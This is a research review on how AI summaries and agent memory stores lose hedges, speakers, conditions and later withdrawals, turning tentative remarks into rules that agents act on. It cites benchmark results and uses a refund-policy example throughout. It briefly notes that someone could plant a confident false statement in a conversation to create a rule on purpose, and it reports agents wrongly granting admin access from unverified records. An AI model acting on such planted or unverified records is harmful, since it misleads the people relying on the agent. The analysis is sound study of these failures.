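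"Which will save money" is an example of the error that *TOFUEVAL*, by Tang and colleagues, calls stating opinion as fact. In one of the paper's real cases, a travel expert said in a television interview, "I think the airlines have forfeited their right to operate" without government intervention. A model's summary read, "Government intervention may be needed as airlines have forfeited the right to self-regulate." The summary hedges the remedy with "may" but presents the expert's judgment of the airlines as fact. A check that only looked for hedges would find "may" and might pass the sentence.

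*TOFUEVAL* also has a category for errors of tense and modality. In one example, a judge's ruling could allow thousands of students to graduate, but the summary said that the judge "has allowed" them to. In a summary of instructions, the same error would present a power to make an exception as an exception already made.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) has a wider category, viewpoint distortion, for summaries that present something a speaker said as fact. It includes speakers' reports of actions. If an assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, an accurate summary reports that the assistant said so, because the summarizer cannot know whether it did. In the same way, "I'll draft something" is evidence only that Sara promised a draft. Ramnath and colleagues consider this error subjective, and think it is acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, for example,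 a conversation between a bank and its client.

Their scheme also covers a question that becomes a statement, as Sara's did. They group this with exaggeration and misread idioms under "changed meaning" and give no separate count for it.

The table gives the measured rates most relevant to these errors. BART, Pegasus and T5 are small models that predate today's chatbots, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the rows above the last two don't show how current models perform.

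| Error | Share of summaries with the error | Models and source texts | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 3–6% of chats; 5–20% of meetings | BART, Pegasus and T5; 100 chats and 20 meetings | Tang, Nair and colleagues |
| Negation (narrow sense) | 1–7% of chats; 5–25% of meetings | The same | Tang, Nair and colleagues |
| Any factual error | 36–50% | Four models based on BART; 150 chats | Wang and colleagues |
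| Any factual error, main topics only | 22% of interviews; 11% of council meetings | GPT-3.5 Turbo; 50 interviews and 50 meetings | Tang and colleagues |
| Viewpoint distortion | 20.8% | Llama 3.3 70B; 192 chats with an AI assistant | Ramnath and colleagues |
| At least one turn missing | 29.7% | The same | Ramnath and colleagues |

The high rates for meetings in the first two rows are based on very little data. With 20 meetings, one summary accounts for five percentage points, so the range for modality errors is one to four summaries per model. Tang, Nair and colleagues also defined errors by comparing the summaries with human-written references. Wang and colleagues later checked references from the same collection of chats and found factual errors in about 17% of them.

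The rates for "any factual error" include wrong names, dates and places, so they are only upper limits on the rates of the errors that matter here. Wang and colleagues found that the most common errors were about who did what to whom, followed by wrong details.

The most useful figure is the 20.8% for viewpoint distortion, since it comes from a fairly recent model and measures a single kind of error. But it doesn't estimate how often minutes turn proposals into decisions. The conversations were 4 to 20 turns between one person and an AI assistant, so there were few decisions to report. Many of the distortions came at the start of a summary, which presented the person's stated reason for asking as fact.

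Ramnath and colleagues report two smaller findings that are worrying for meetings. The turns that summaries left out were mostly from the middle of the conversation, which is where Omar raised his question in the store credit meeting. Some summaries also changed the order of turns. Typically, a person made a request and gave details only after the assistant asked a clarifying question, but the summary put the details before the question. In a meeting, such reordering could make an objection raised after an approval look as though it had been settled beforehand.

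Models were poor at finding some of these errors in other models' summaries. Ramnath and colleagues measured the models' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on summaries with and without the error, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 scored 78% on viewpoint distortion but only 55% on changed meaning, the category that includes questions turned into statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57% and 52%, respectively. The researchers suspect that the models tolerate changes in meaning more than the study's annotators did. Newer models may do better.

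### Evidence that only one person has

Omar's question was easy to leave out partly because only he asked it. Summaries may favour what many people said over a single dissent. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with groups of AI agents.

They wrote 60 decision problems, each with three options and 12 facts. Five facts supported the best option, three were decoys (true and relevant facts that favoured a competitor), and four were irrelevant. In one problem, a hospital had to choose a supplier of scanners. The competing supplier had passed every electrical safety inspection but had taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that included only the inspections could lead the hospital to the wrong supplier without stating anything false.

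Each problem had a group of four agents. Imel and colleagues varied whether all four agents or only one held a given kind of fact, and kept the wording of the facts the same. The agents stated every fact they held in a scripted discussion. The researchers then condensed the discussion into a short memory, and the same model, in a separate call, chose an option from the memory alone.

The prompt for one kind of memory, an evidence-preserving summary, required every distinct piece of evidence with its conditions, any uncertainty and any disagreement between participants, and prohibited recommendations. The other kinds were made by copying whole statements in a fixed order of priority up to the length limit. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the best option when the limit was 60% of the length of the full list of facts. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5 7B, then Llama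 3.1 8B.

| Memory | All versions | Best option's evidence held singly, decoys held by all | Best option's evidence held by all, decoys held singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-preserving summary | 72 / 59 | 51 / 44 | 89 / 71 |
| Copies, earliest statements first | 61 / 62 | 20 / 21 | 94 / 94 |
| Copies, rarest statements first | 64 / 63 | 94 / 94 | 29 / 29 |
| Copies, relevant statements first | 73 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 70 / 76 |
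| Every fact, no length limit | 73 / 73 | 53 / 57 | 90 / 85 |
| No memory | 42 / 31 | 42 / 31 | 42 / 31 |

On average, the evidence-preserving summary did about as well as the full list of facts for Qwen, but worse than statements copied at random (63%) for Llama. Imel and colleagues did not test an ordinary summary, so it is unclear whether the request to preserve evidence helped.

When the evidence for the best option came from single agents and all four agents held the decoys, Qwen's accuracy with the summary fell from 89% to 51%. It fell almost as far, from 90% to 53%, when the memory contained every fact. With the full list, the problem was how the model weighed the evidence, because none was missing. The drop with the summary is therefore not clear support for the worry about dissent.

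Part of the cause was that every copied statement began with the names of the agents who had made it, and the deciding model gave more weight to statements with more names. In the version where this did the most harm, removing the names from the full list raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 24 for the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which reached 97%. But removing them lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points when the evidence for the best option was widely shared and the evidence for the decoys was not. Even so, four names were no better evidence than one, because the researchers had assigned the shared facts to all four agents.

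Imel and colleagues did not measure which facts survived in the summaries, only in the copied memories, so it is unclear whether the summaries left out facts that only one agent held. In the copied memories, the facts that survived depended heavily on which statements were copied first. On an earlier set of 65 problems, copying the earliest statements first retained 86% of the facts that every agent held but only 26% of those that one agent held, because the first speaker had stated all the shared facts and these used up most of the available space. The model then chose correctly in only 22% to 26% of the problems.

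Preferring rare statements worked very well when the rare facts were the useful ones and very badly when they were the decoys, so it is not a general solution. Putting relevant statements first gave more consistent results but let the decoys in, since they were relevant too.

When the agents talked freely instead of following a script, they left most of their evidence out of the discussion, so no summary could recover it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, by a text-matching count that would miss paraphrases. The deciding model was right 26% of the time when it read the whole transcript, 36% with no notes and 90% with every fact. Asking the agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised accuracy with the full transcript by 25 to 31 percentage points for Llama but made no detectable difference for Qwen. In those richer Llama discussions,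 the choice of memory mattered again. The evidence-preserving summary led to the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 23% for copying the earliest statements.

These results support a narrower claim than the original worry. Models that decide from notes can give too much weight to widely held evidence, and notes that fill up from the start of a discussion can omit what only one person knew. The study did not test dissent, which differs from a rare fact because its importance depends on who dissents. In the store credit meeting, the manager's one remark about waiting until next month would outweigh support from any number of colleagues. The minutes would record the wrong outcome if remarks were ranked by how many people shared them or all given equal weight.

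### Evaluations of meeting summaries

Recent evaluations of meeting tools mostly score general qualities. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) prompts an AI judge to rate minutes on adequacy, fluency, grammaticality and relevance. The store credit minutes are fluent, grammatical and relevant, so only the adequacy score could reveal the error. Adequacy is defined as how much of a reference text's meaning the minutes express.

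*MeetBench-XL* (2026) scores responses on factual accuracy, completeness, conciseness, clear structure and how well they meet the user's need. A misreported decision should lower the accuracy score, but so would a wrong date, and a user could not tell from the score alone which error had occurred.

*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) compares summaries with a list of reference items. Coverage is the share of items that a judge finds in the summary, and completeness is how much of each covered item's content the summary retains. Together, they distinguish summaries that mention many points briefly from those that describe a few in detail. But a summary that reported a deferred proposal as agreed could still score well on both, as it could on other measures of retention.

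Older automatic metrics are even less reliable. Kirstein and colleagues compared common metrics with human judgments of 175 summaries of 35 meetings. For about a third of the combinations of metric and error type, the score either did not reflect the error or was better when the error was present. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, gave better scores to summaries that attributed statements to the wrong people.

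None of these measures separates decisions that stood from those that a later turn deferred or reversed, and no published evaluation of meeting assistants appears to do so. How often notetakers record a deferred proposal as a decision is therefore unknown. To measure this, evaluators would need reference minutes that give each proposal's final status and name the person who settled it.

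## How later corrections and withdrawals get lost

People who change an instruction rarely repeat it in full. "Scrap the $200 idea," for example, makes sense only to a reader who knows what the idea was. To record a reversal correctly, a system that summarizes messages or keeps notes on them has to detect that a message changes something, find the earlier statement it refers to, determine how much of that statement changes, give it the right new status, and keep that status through later updates of the record.

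In *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme to test memory systems, describing each change by its trigger, target and scope, and by the state before and after it.

### A failure at each step

A system can easily miss that the support manager's fourth message, "Gift cards are fine for this week's outage", changes an earlier rule. The message has no word such as "instead" or "cancel", so the system may save it alongside "Never refund gift cards" as a new, unconnected fact.

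An assistant can struggle to tell which statement a correction applies to when several are about the same subject. For example, "Forget receipts until the audit is over" might follow both Sara's opinion about receipts and the manager's rule requiring them. If the assistant connects the message only to Sara's opinion, it will keep asking for receipts during the audit. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related error in agents' work on revised requests. The agents often picked up the new value but put it in the wrong field of a software command.

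When a rule is partly withdrawn, a system has to work out which parts still apply. If it reads the gift-card exception too broadly, it deletes the ban altogether. Similarly, it could take "Scrap the $200 idea" as cancelling everything about approval thresholds, including the $100 rule.

Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, tested whether models can withdraw only the actions they should. Each of 350 scenarios listed planned actions and the facts and permissions they depended on. When a fact or permission no longer held, the model had to withdraw the affected actions, continue the others, and resume a withdrawn action once someone had fixed the problem. Three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. They never resumed one correctly, but they had few chances to because they had withdrawn so few. They chose from eight labelled responses,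 so they may have stopped some actions under another label. Results from such small models are a poor guide to commercial assistants, but few tests check for resumption at all.

Changing the status is hardest when the manager withdraws an idea that was never adopted. Suppose the assistant treated "I'm leaning towards $200" as an update and overwrote the $100 threshold. When the manager scraps the idea, the assistant deletes the $200 figure and has no threshold left. It should instead close the proposal and keep the $100 threshold, but it can do this only if it recorded the $200 figure as a proposal. Treating a tentative message as a rule can therefore cause an error when the manager withdraws the idea, even if the assistant understands the withdrawal.

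A store that can only keep or delete rules also cannot record a suspension, such as the one on receipts. Work based on the old instruction may also need correcting. Zhang and colleagues point out that an obsolete request can survive in the plans and conclusions it produced. If the assistant had drafted a customer notice about automatic refunds up to $200, deleting the $200 note would not correct that notice.

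Commercial memory products often fail to record that an instruction has been replaced. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five of them plain text in which one instruction, usually a company policy, replaced another. Zep marked the old version as revoked in six of nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. The other three, cognee, langmem and mem0, stored both versions and never marked the old one as revoked, which leaves an agent to choose between them.

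An assistant can record a rule's status correctly and still lose it later. The note "Receipts above $50, suspended until the audit ends" may become "Receipts above $50" when the assistant next shortens its notes. If it no longer has the original messages, it cannot tell from the new note that the rule was suspended.

### Why sequences of changes are hardest

Hao and colleagues scored these operations separately. They generated 403 conversations in which users state facts, correct them, ask the assistant to forget them, or hint at a preference. Some conversations combine several of these changes in sequence, four on average. The researchers then asked 2,006 questions in two settings. In one, the relevant conversation, about 2,600 tokens (word fragments) long, came just before the question. In the other, they scattered it through about 61,000 tokens of mostly unrelated chat.

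The table averages their results for seven models that read the whole history, in percent of questions answered correctly.

| What the model had to handle | Evidence just before the question | Evidence scattered through a long history | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new fact | 91.2 | 81.8 | 9.4 |
| A request to forget a fact | 85.7 | 76.7 | 9.0 |
| A corrected fact | 87.9 | 81.5 | 6.4 |
| A preference implied by clues | 81.9 | 75.5 | 6.4 |
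| An ordered sequence of changes | 89.1 | 74.4 | 14.7 |

Questions that asked for the sequence of states were among the easier ones when the evidence was close by and the hardest when it was scattered. Scores dropped much more on these questions, from 74%–93% with the evidence close by to 21%–60% with it scattered. Yet the same models were right 88% to 98% of the time in the long history when they only had to pick the correct item from a set of easily confused candidates.

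This is partly because errors accumulate. A model usually needs to find only one passage and apply one change to handle a single correction, but to reconstruct a sequence it has to find every change, put them in order and apply each one to the result of the last. If it handled each of four changes correctly 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since some questions asked about only part of a sequence, but the result is in the range that Hao and colleagues observed.

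Searching for relevant messages can also lose their order. GPT-4.1-mini reconstructed 7% of the sequences when it answered from individually retrieved turns, compared with 55% when the search returned whole sessions. For single corrections, it scored 52% with individual turns and 82% with whole sessions. A turn that reads "Forget receipts until the audit is over" is hard to use without the rule it suspends. Retrieving only the rule is worse, because nothing in it shows that it was suspended.

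Withdrawals that offer no replacement may be harder for models to handle than corrections. With a long history, the seven models leaked 12% to 27% of the values that users had asked them to forget, but gave an outdated value in place of its correction only 2% to 4% of the time. A correction gives the model a new value to state, whereas "Scrap the $200 idea" does not. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a model can leak a forgotten value just by mentioning it, even when it correctly says "You dropped the $200 idea."

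Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, one of the memory systems tested, so MemOS's lead over its competitor Mem0 (78.5% to 54.3% overall) needs independent confirmation. A simple search over whole sessions scored higher than both, at 84.5%. GPT-4o scored the diagnostic measures, and Hao and colleagues attribute some odd results to unstable judging.

### Corrections that the model can see

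Researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer alone why a reversal failed. The reversal may have been missing from the text the model read, the model may have read it but not applied it, or the system may have applied it and later overwritten it. The second explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can keep the whole conversation in the model's context.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, did this with tasks that have known answers. They treated each task as the user's final request and worked backwards to create earlier turns, where the simulated user could hold back a detail, give one that later changed (New York, then Brooklyn), or start with a related task, such as finding a restaurant before booking it. The main test used each kind of change twice, for up to seven turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved.

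| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revising details lowered scores by only two to four points in three of the domains. The software score rose, but with only 50 software tasks, a difference of four points means little. Switching tasks lowered scores the most in maths and database queries, while holding back details did so in web search. With all the changes combined, the nine models in the study lost 16 to 22 points in maths. Three models also dropped to zero on software repair, but this is weak evidence about reversals because at least some of them had used up their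 allowance of tool calls.

After each turn of the maths conversations, Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time when the user had revised two details and 82% when the user had switched tasks twice, so part of the failure is in tracking the request. Another part is in acting on it, since restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to only 75%, short of the 80% it reached with a single message.

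In the support manager's case, this suggests that an assistant would usually handle a change from $100 to $150 correctly. It would be more likely to make a mistake after switching from drafting the policy to answering a customer, when it has to apply the current threshold in a different task.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger losses in conversations with more discarded material. Their simulated users replaced values and withdrew constraints, and they included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would make the final answer wrong. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in one message, and 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations.

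When the conversation stated the whole task at the start and then added only neutral confirmations, the average task score was 73.4%, close to the 77.8% for a single message. Conversations of the same length with changes scored 46.9%, so length alone does not explain the loss. But these conversations also revealed the task piece by piece, which Tack and colleagues found can lower scores even when nothing changes. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the harm from reversals.

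A further test by Zhang and colleagues helps separate failures to track the current request from failures to act on it. At medium difficulty, Qwen3.5-122B scored 36.7% from the raw conversation. When the researchers added the correct final request, it scored 54.9%, which closed about 44% of the gap to the single-message score of 77.8%. The rest of the gap remained despite this addition, with the older statements still in view. Two tools that automatically summarize or compact the history scored 35.4% and 39.2%, so neither clearly improved on the raw conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a compressed history can keep both the old value and the new one, so the model must still determine which one applies.

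An agent can acknowledge a change without carrying it out. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that was comparing walking and driving times when the user gave it a new starting point. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported the times from that location.

*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) tests withdrawn instructions most directly. A simulated user told a coding model to include several extra functions in its program, then withdrew one of these requirements and kept the rest. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1% of programs when there were two requirements, 24% when there were five, and 40% when there were eight. It occasionally put the function next to a comment saying that the function had been removed.

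In a separate experiment, adding one sentence to record the withdrawal lowered the rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no detectable difference. The added sentence gave the model no new information, since the withdrawal was already in its context. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never wrote the withdrawn function in about 600 programs each. Zhu tested only Python tasks with instructions in Chinese, but the result is good evidence that stronger models can follow a plainly stated withdrawal when it is in their context.

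### Corrections that drop out of the notes

An assistant that works for months cannot always reread everything. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured what happens when a model has to rely on its own notes. The test used 78 questions from LongMemEval, a collection of long conversations with a category for facts that change between sessions. In one condition, the model read all the relevant sessions, about two per question. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters (roughly 50 words) after each, and then answered from the note alone.

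GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly from the full text of the sessions and 77% from its notes. It got 13 questions right only with the full text and one right only with the notes, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 fell from 91% to 64% and GPT-4.1-mini from 82% to 63%. The models usually answered correctly when they could reread the sessions, so they mostly understood the corrections.

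However, much of the loss may have nothing to do with reversals. Patel did not test facts that stayed the same, and a 50-word note would lose many of those too. In one example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel, when the correct answer was that she had moved to the suburbs. This error is less dangerous than giving her old address, because a user who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. Patel does not say how often the models gave outdated values, so the 15-point drop does not measure how often the notes lost reversals.

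*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping the whole conversation is not always enough either, because models may make little use of a correction even when it is in the text they can read. Its benchmark, BEAM, has 100 artificial conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, with questions on ten memory skills. On questions about updated facts, three models that can read a million tokens scored 0.13 to 0.30 out of 1 at the shortest length and 0.11 to 0.16 at a million tokens. The same models scored 0.28 to 0.34 when a search picked out five relevant exchanges from the longer conversations.

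On the benchmark's contradiction resolution task, which requires a model to notice and reconcile conflicting statements, no model scored above 0.06 with any method or at any length. The three models tested, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano, are now old, and newer ones probably do better. Patel cites a more recent result from a test that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI reports that its memory feature successfully updated outdated information 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024.

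### Corrections that later notes overwrite

A second experiment by Patel comes closest to testing whether a correction survives later updates. GPT-4.1-mini answered 25 of the questions after conversations of about 2 sessions and again after about 48, with the same 300-character limit. Its score fell from 17 correct answers (68%) to 7 (28%). The added sessions were distractors that did not change the fact again, so the model only had to keep the right information in a note that it rewrote 24 times as often.

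Giving the model more room for notes produced no detectable recovery. With about 7,150 characters, it again got 7 of 25 right, though four of the seven correct answers were to different questions than before. A moderate benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of 25. Patel, who is affiliated with Vrin and released software for training models to keep facts current, has an interest in the conclusion that bigger models and memories are not enough.

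Patel attributes the fall to facts that were squeezed out of the notes or overwritten by outdated ones, but doesn't count how often each happened. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to inspect the notes after every session and see whether the model never recorded the correction or recorded it and later removed it in a rewrite.

Of the three explanations, the best supported is therefore that models fail to apply visible reversals, especially when a conversation contains many changes or the model is weak. Patel's comparison of notes with full text is good evidence that information also goes missing before the model answers. Overwriting is plausible and fits the fall over 48 sessions, but none of these studies observed it directly.

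### From changed facts to withdrawn rules

Most of these tests concern facts and task details, such as where someone lives or which city a search should cover. Zhu and Shen and colleagues tested withdrawn requirements and policies, but only in programming tasks and nine short scenarios. Nobody has measured how often a summary of a manager's instructions presents a withdrawn rule as current, so any rate has to be inferred.

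Rules are easier to track in some ways. Managers often announce a withdrawal plainly, with words such as "scrap" or "forget". When Patel tested leading models on artificial conversations with equally explicit updates, those that could see the whole history answered every question correctly. The harder LongMemEval questions involve changes that people mention in passing.

Rules are harder than facts in other ways too. A question such as "Where did Rachel move to?" identifies the fact the model needs to find. A customer asking for a refund does not mention that the manager has suspended the receipts rule, so the assistant has to check without being prompted. For most facts, the latest value is also the right one, but this is not true of the gift-card messages.

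A capable assistant probably rarely misses a single explicit withdrawal it has just read, but misses more as changes accumulate and notes replace the original messages. It would probably handle "Scrap the $200 idea" correctly that afternoon. The suspension of the receipts rule is more likely to get lost, because every rewrite of the notes has to include it until the audit ends, and then the assistant has to remember to lift it.

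## How remarks stored in agent memory become rules that are acted on

Many assistants keep a store of short records instead of one running note. A language model reads a conversation, writes down what seems worth keeping and adds it to the store. In a new session weeks later, software searches the store and gives the assistant the records that best match its task. The assistant then acts on those records, often without seeing the messages they came from.

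*MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) divides this process into summarization, storage and retrieval. In the memory product mem0, a model first extracts separate facts from the conversation. It then decides whether to add each fact to the store, update an existing record or delete one. When a question comes in later, the software converts it to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with the one for each record, and returns the few records that match most closely.

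The assistant may retrieve any record without the others, so the model has to rewrite messages that depend on the conversation around them, and each rewrite can lose information. The records below are invented, but each could plausibly result from extracting facts from the support manager's messages.

| Message | Possible record | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| I'm leaning towards $200, let me think. | The refund approval threshold is $200. | The hedge |
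| Sara thinks we should require receipts. | Refunds should require receipts. | The speaker |
| Require receipts above $50. | Refunds require receipts. | The condition |
| Gift cards are fine for this week's outage. | Gift cards are refundable this week. | The date and the reason |

The gift-card record will look current whenever someone reads it, because "this week" no longer refers to any particular week.

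Extraction prompts can encourage such losses. A plain extraction prompt in Kwon (2026), *Manufactured Confidence*, tells the model to extract "durable facts" that "a later agent can rely on". A remark like "I'm leaning towards $200" is not a durable fact, so a model that follows the prompt closely has to leave it out or make it firmer. The prompt in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, tells the model to give information about the user in as much detail as possible, then merge it with the previous summary into a new one. It does not mention how sure the user was or when they said something.

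### What memory products store

Kwon gave mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, a short note saying that a colleague named Alice was now an admin. In the scenario, Alice had only viewer access, the lowest of four levels. Both products stored the claim as fact in all ten runs, without recording who had made it. They did the same with five different wordings of the note. One wording mentioned the promotion between a remark about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye ("Alice made admin last Friday"), and mem0 recorded, "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem recorded that the promotion happened "last week", which has the same problem as the gift-card record. A comparison store that saved each message verbatim never turned the note into an unattributed fact.

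The 100% rate measures how often the products recorded a claim without showing that someone had said it. Kwon describes the failure as rewriting a hedged remark into a confident one, but the five notes, though casual, contained no hedges, and one began "Just confirming". The scoring counted a record as a failure if it kept the claim and dropped every word that showed a source, such as "said" or "noted". The verbatim store put "user:" in front of each message, so it could hardly fail.

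A smaller test of Zep, which stores facts as a network of dated links, did use real hedges. For twelve invented people, Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as plain fact, but it recorded "rumor has it" as plain fact for eleven of them and dropped the source of an attributed claim for all twelve. Zep kept the original message alongside the new record, so an assistant could still check it. On these results, "I'm leaning towards $200" would have a fair chance of staying tentative, while Sara's opinion about receipts could easily lose her name. The test covered only twelve names in one product, but models also did much worse with other people's beliefs than with the writer's own when Murzaku and Rambow tested them on news reports.

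### Which wordings agents act on

A firm record does harm only if the agent treats it differently from a tentative one. To test this, Kwon skipped the memory products and put one false sentence about Alice directly into an agent's instructions. The agent controlled access to resources and could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it could not reliably determine the person's clearance.

The table shows the percentage of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted. A model that took the sentence at face value granted everything an admin could open, and so wrongly granted 81% of these requests. A score of 81 therefore means that the wording gave no protection.

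| Wording of the record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, credited to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
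| Hedged, with "a user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Reportedly" an admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |

Naming a source made almost no difference to any model except Claude Haiku 4.5. The models treated an unnamed user's statement much like an official record, as long as both were worded firmly. So keeping the speaker's name in a summary of instructions is not enough. "Sara says receipts are required" could lead an agent to demand receipts even though Sara has no authority to require them. "Sara thinks we should require receipts" would probably make the agent more careful.

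"Reportedly" was the exception among the hedges. Kwon read the reasons three models gave for 19 wrong grants each. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned that the word signals uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of its 19 explanations but granted the request anyway. A model's stated reasons are an imperfect guide to how it decided, but GPT-4o mini and Llama seem to have overlooked the hedge, while Claude seems to have noticed it and judged the evidence good enough.

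Other words for second-hand information had no consistent effect. All three models tested treated "sources say" like a plain assertion. With "I heard", Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrongly granted a request, while Llama did so as often as with no hedge. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, so newer models may make this error less often.

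When Alice was an admin but the record listed her as a viewer without qualification, all three models tested denied every legitimate request, so they were not simply inclined to say yes. In the refund example, customers would lose money they were owed if a tentative ban had become a rule.

Hedges helped less in a second task, closer to the refund case, in which an agent approved expenses against a remaining budget. When the record gave an inflated figure as fact, every model wrongly approved 38% of 40 requests. When the record said "probably around" that figure, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 5%, but Llama was still at 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 33%, and the other two at 38%. Only a note that nobody had ever reconciled the figure brought all five models down to 5% or less. One possible reason is that "probably around $5,000" suggests a figure that is roughly right, while "probably an admin" leaves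 open whether Alice is an admin at all. A record that says "the threshold is probably $200" might therefore do very little to protect the manager.

Kwon built all of these scenarios by hand, so the percentages are not estimates of how often agents in real use go wrong. In the main tests, the models always chose the most likely next word, so running them again would give nearly the same answers. The access test gave the same broad pattern when repeated with some randomness. The agent also had only the record to rely on, and it did much better when it could check a second source.

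### Corrections that never reach the store

A record that was accurate at first can also cause harm. Kwon wrote longer sessions in which someone mentioned early on that Alice was an admin before moving on to unrelated subjects. Alice later lost her admin access. In some sessions the user mentioned this change before the end, and in the others it happened where the assistant could not see it.

When the correction was in the same session, both mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. LangMem's record listed Alice as a viewer and added that someone had briefly made her an admin. Without the correction, both products kept the old promotion in all four sessions, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0's records and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem's.

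This differs from the usual dropped reversal because the conversation the model summarized contained no reversal. Suppose the manager tells the support team by phone that the $100 threshold no longer applies. The assistant's record of message 1 still faithfully summarizes what it read, but the assistant will go on approving refunds. Mem0's example included an approximate date, so Kwon is not quite right to argue that the stored fact carries no trace of its age. But the date apparently did little good by itself. The agent would also need a reason to think the fact might have expired, or an instruction to check old records before using them.

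The perfect score for corrections in the same session also deserves some caution. Shen and colleagues found that mem0 and LangMem kept both versions of a replaced policy without marking the old one as revoked. Kwon's test used only four sessions with a correction, and each stated plainly that Alice had lost her access. The test shows that the products can record a clear reversal, but gives little idea of how reliably they do so.

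Once a wrong record is in the store, later updates often leave it there. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into the memory of an agent that handles both text and images, and 80% of the distorted records were still present at the end of the conversation. The distorted records raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. The increase was 10 points when other records or saved images supported the right answer, and 68 points when they did not. The test covered only 20 scenes and one model, but the pattern fits Kwon's finding that agents rely heavily on a firm record when they have nothing to compare it with.

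The same weakness would let anyone who can add a confident false statement to a conversation plant a rule on purpose.

### Losing the words "only if"

Many rules apply only in certain cases, and a record of a rule can omit the condition while keeping the rest. Garg and colleagues tested this with short essays about invented people and pets, each containing one conditional habit among several unconditional facts. In one essay, Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The researchers then asked whether Sylas, who had just been meditating, would draw one now. A memory system that had stored only that Sylas draws elaborate maps would probably answer "yes" incorrectly.

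The researchers wrote 100 questions in an easy version and 100 in a hard one. In the easy version, a single sentence contained the whole rule, so a system could answer correctly by copying it. In the hard version, one sentence described the habit, another gave the circumstances, and a third hinted at the connection, with unrelated sentences between them. The hard essays never used "if" or "only when". The hard version resembles a manager's messages, where a rule may be in one message and its limits in another, though managers usually state conditions more directly.

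Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems: mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. An AI judge compared the original text with the stored and retrieved records to find where each failure began. In the hard version, summarization was the main problem for all four systems, which compressed the essays so much that they lost or changed important details. StructMem, which stores facts as a network, did comparatively well on conditional habits but very badly on questions that required gathering several separate preferences. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern and was the only system that often failed to store information at all, mainly when the text was long.

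Thorne, another invented character, builds clockwork automatons "only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher". The retrieved records mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart on the workshop wall, but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered, "Probably not a full new build right now", and added that he might tinker. The correct answer was no. The $50 in "Require receipts above $50" could be lost in the same way, and the record would still look complete if it mentioned receipts and amounts.

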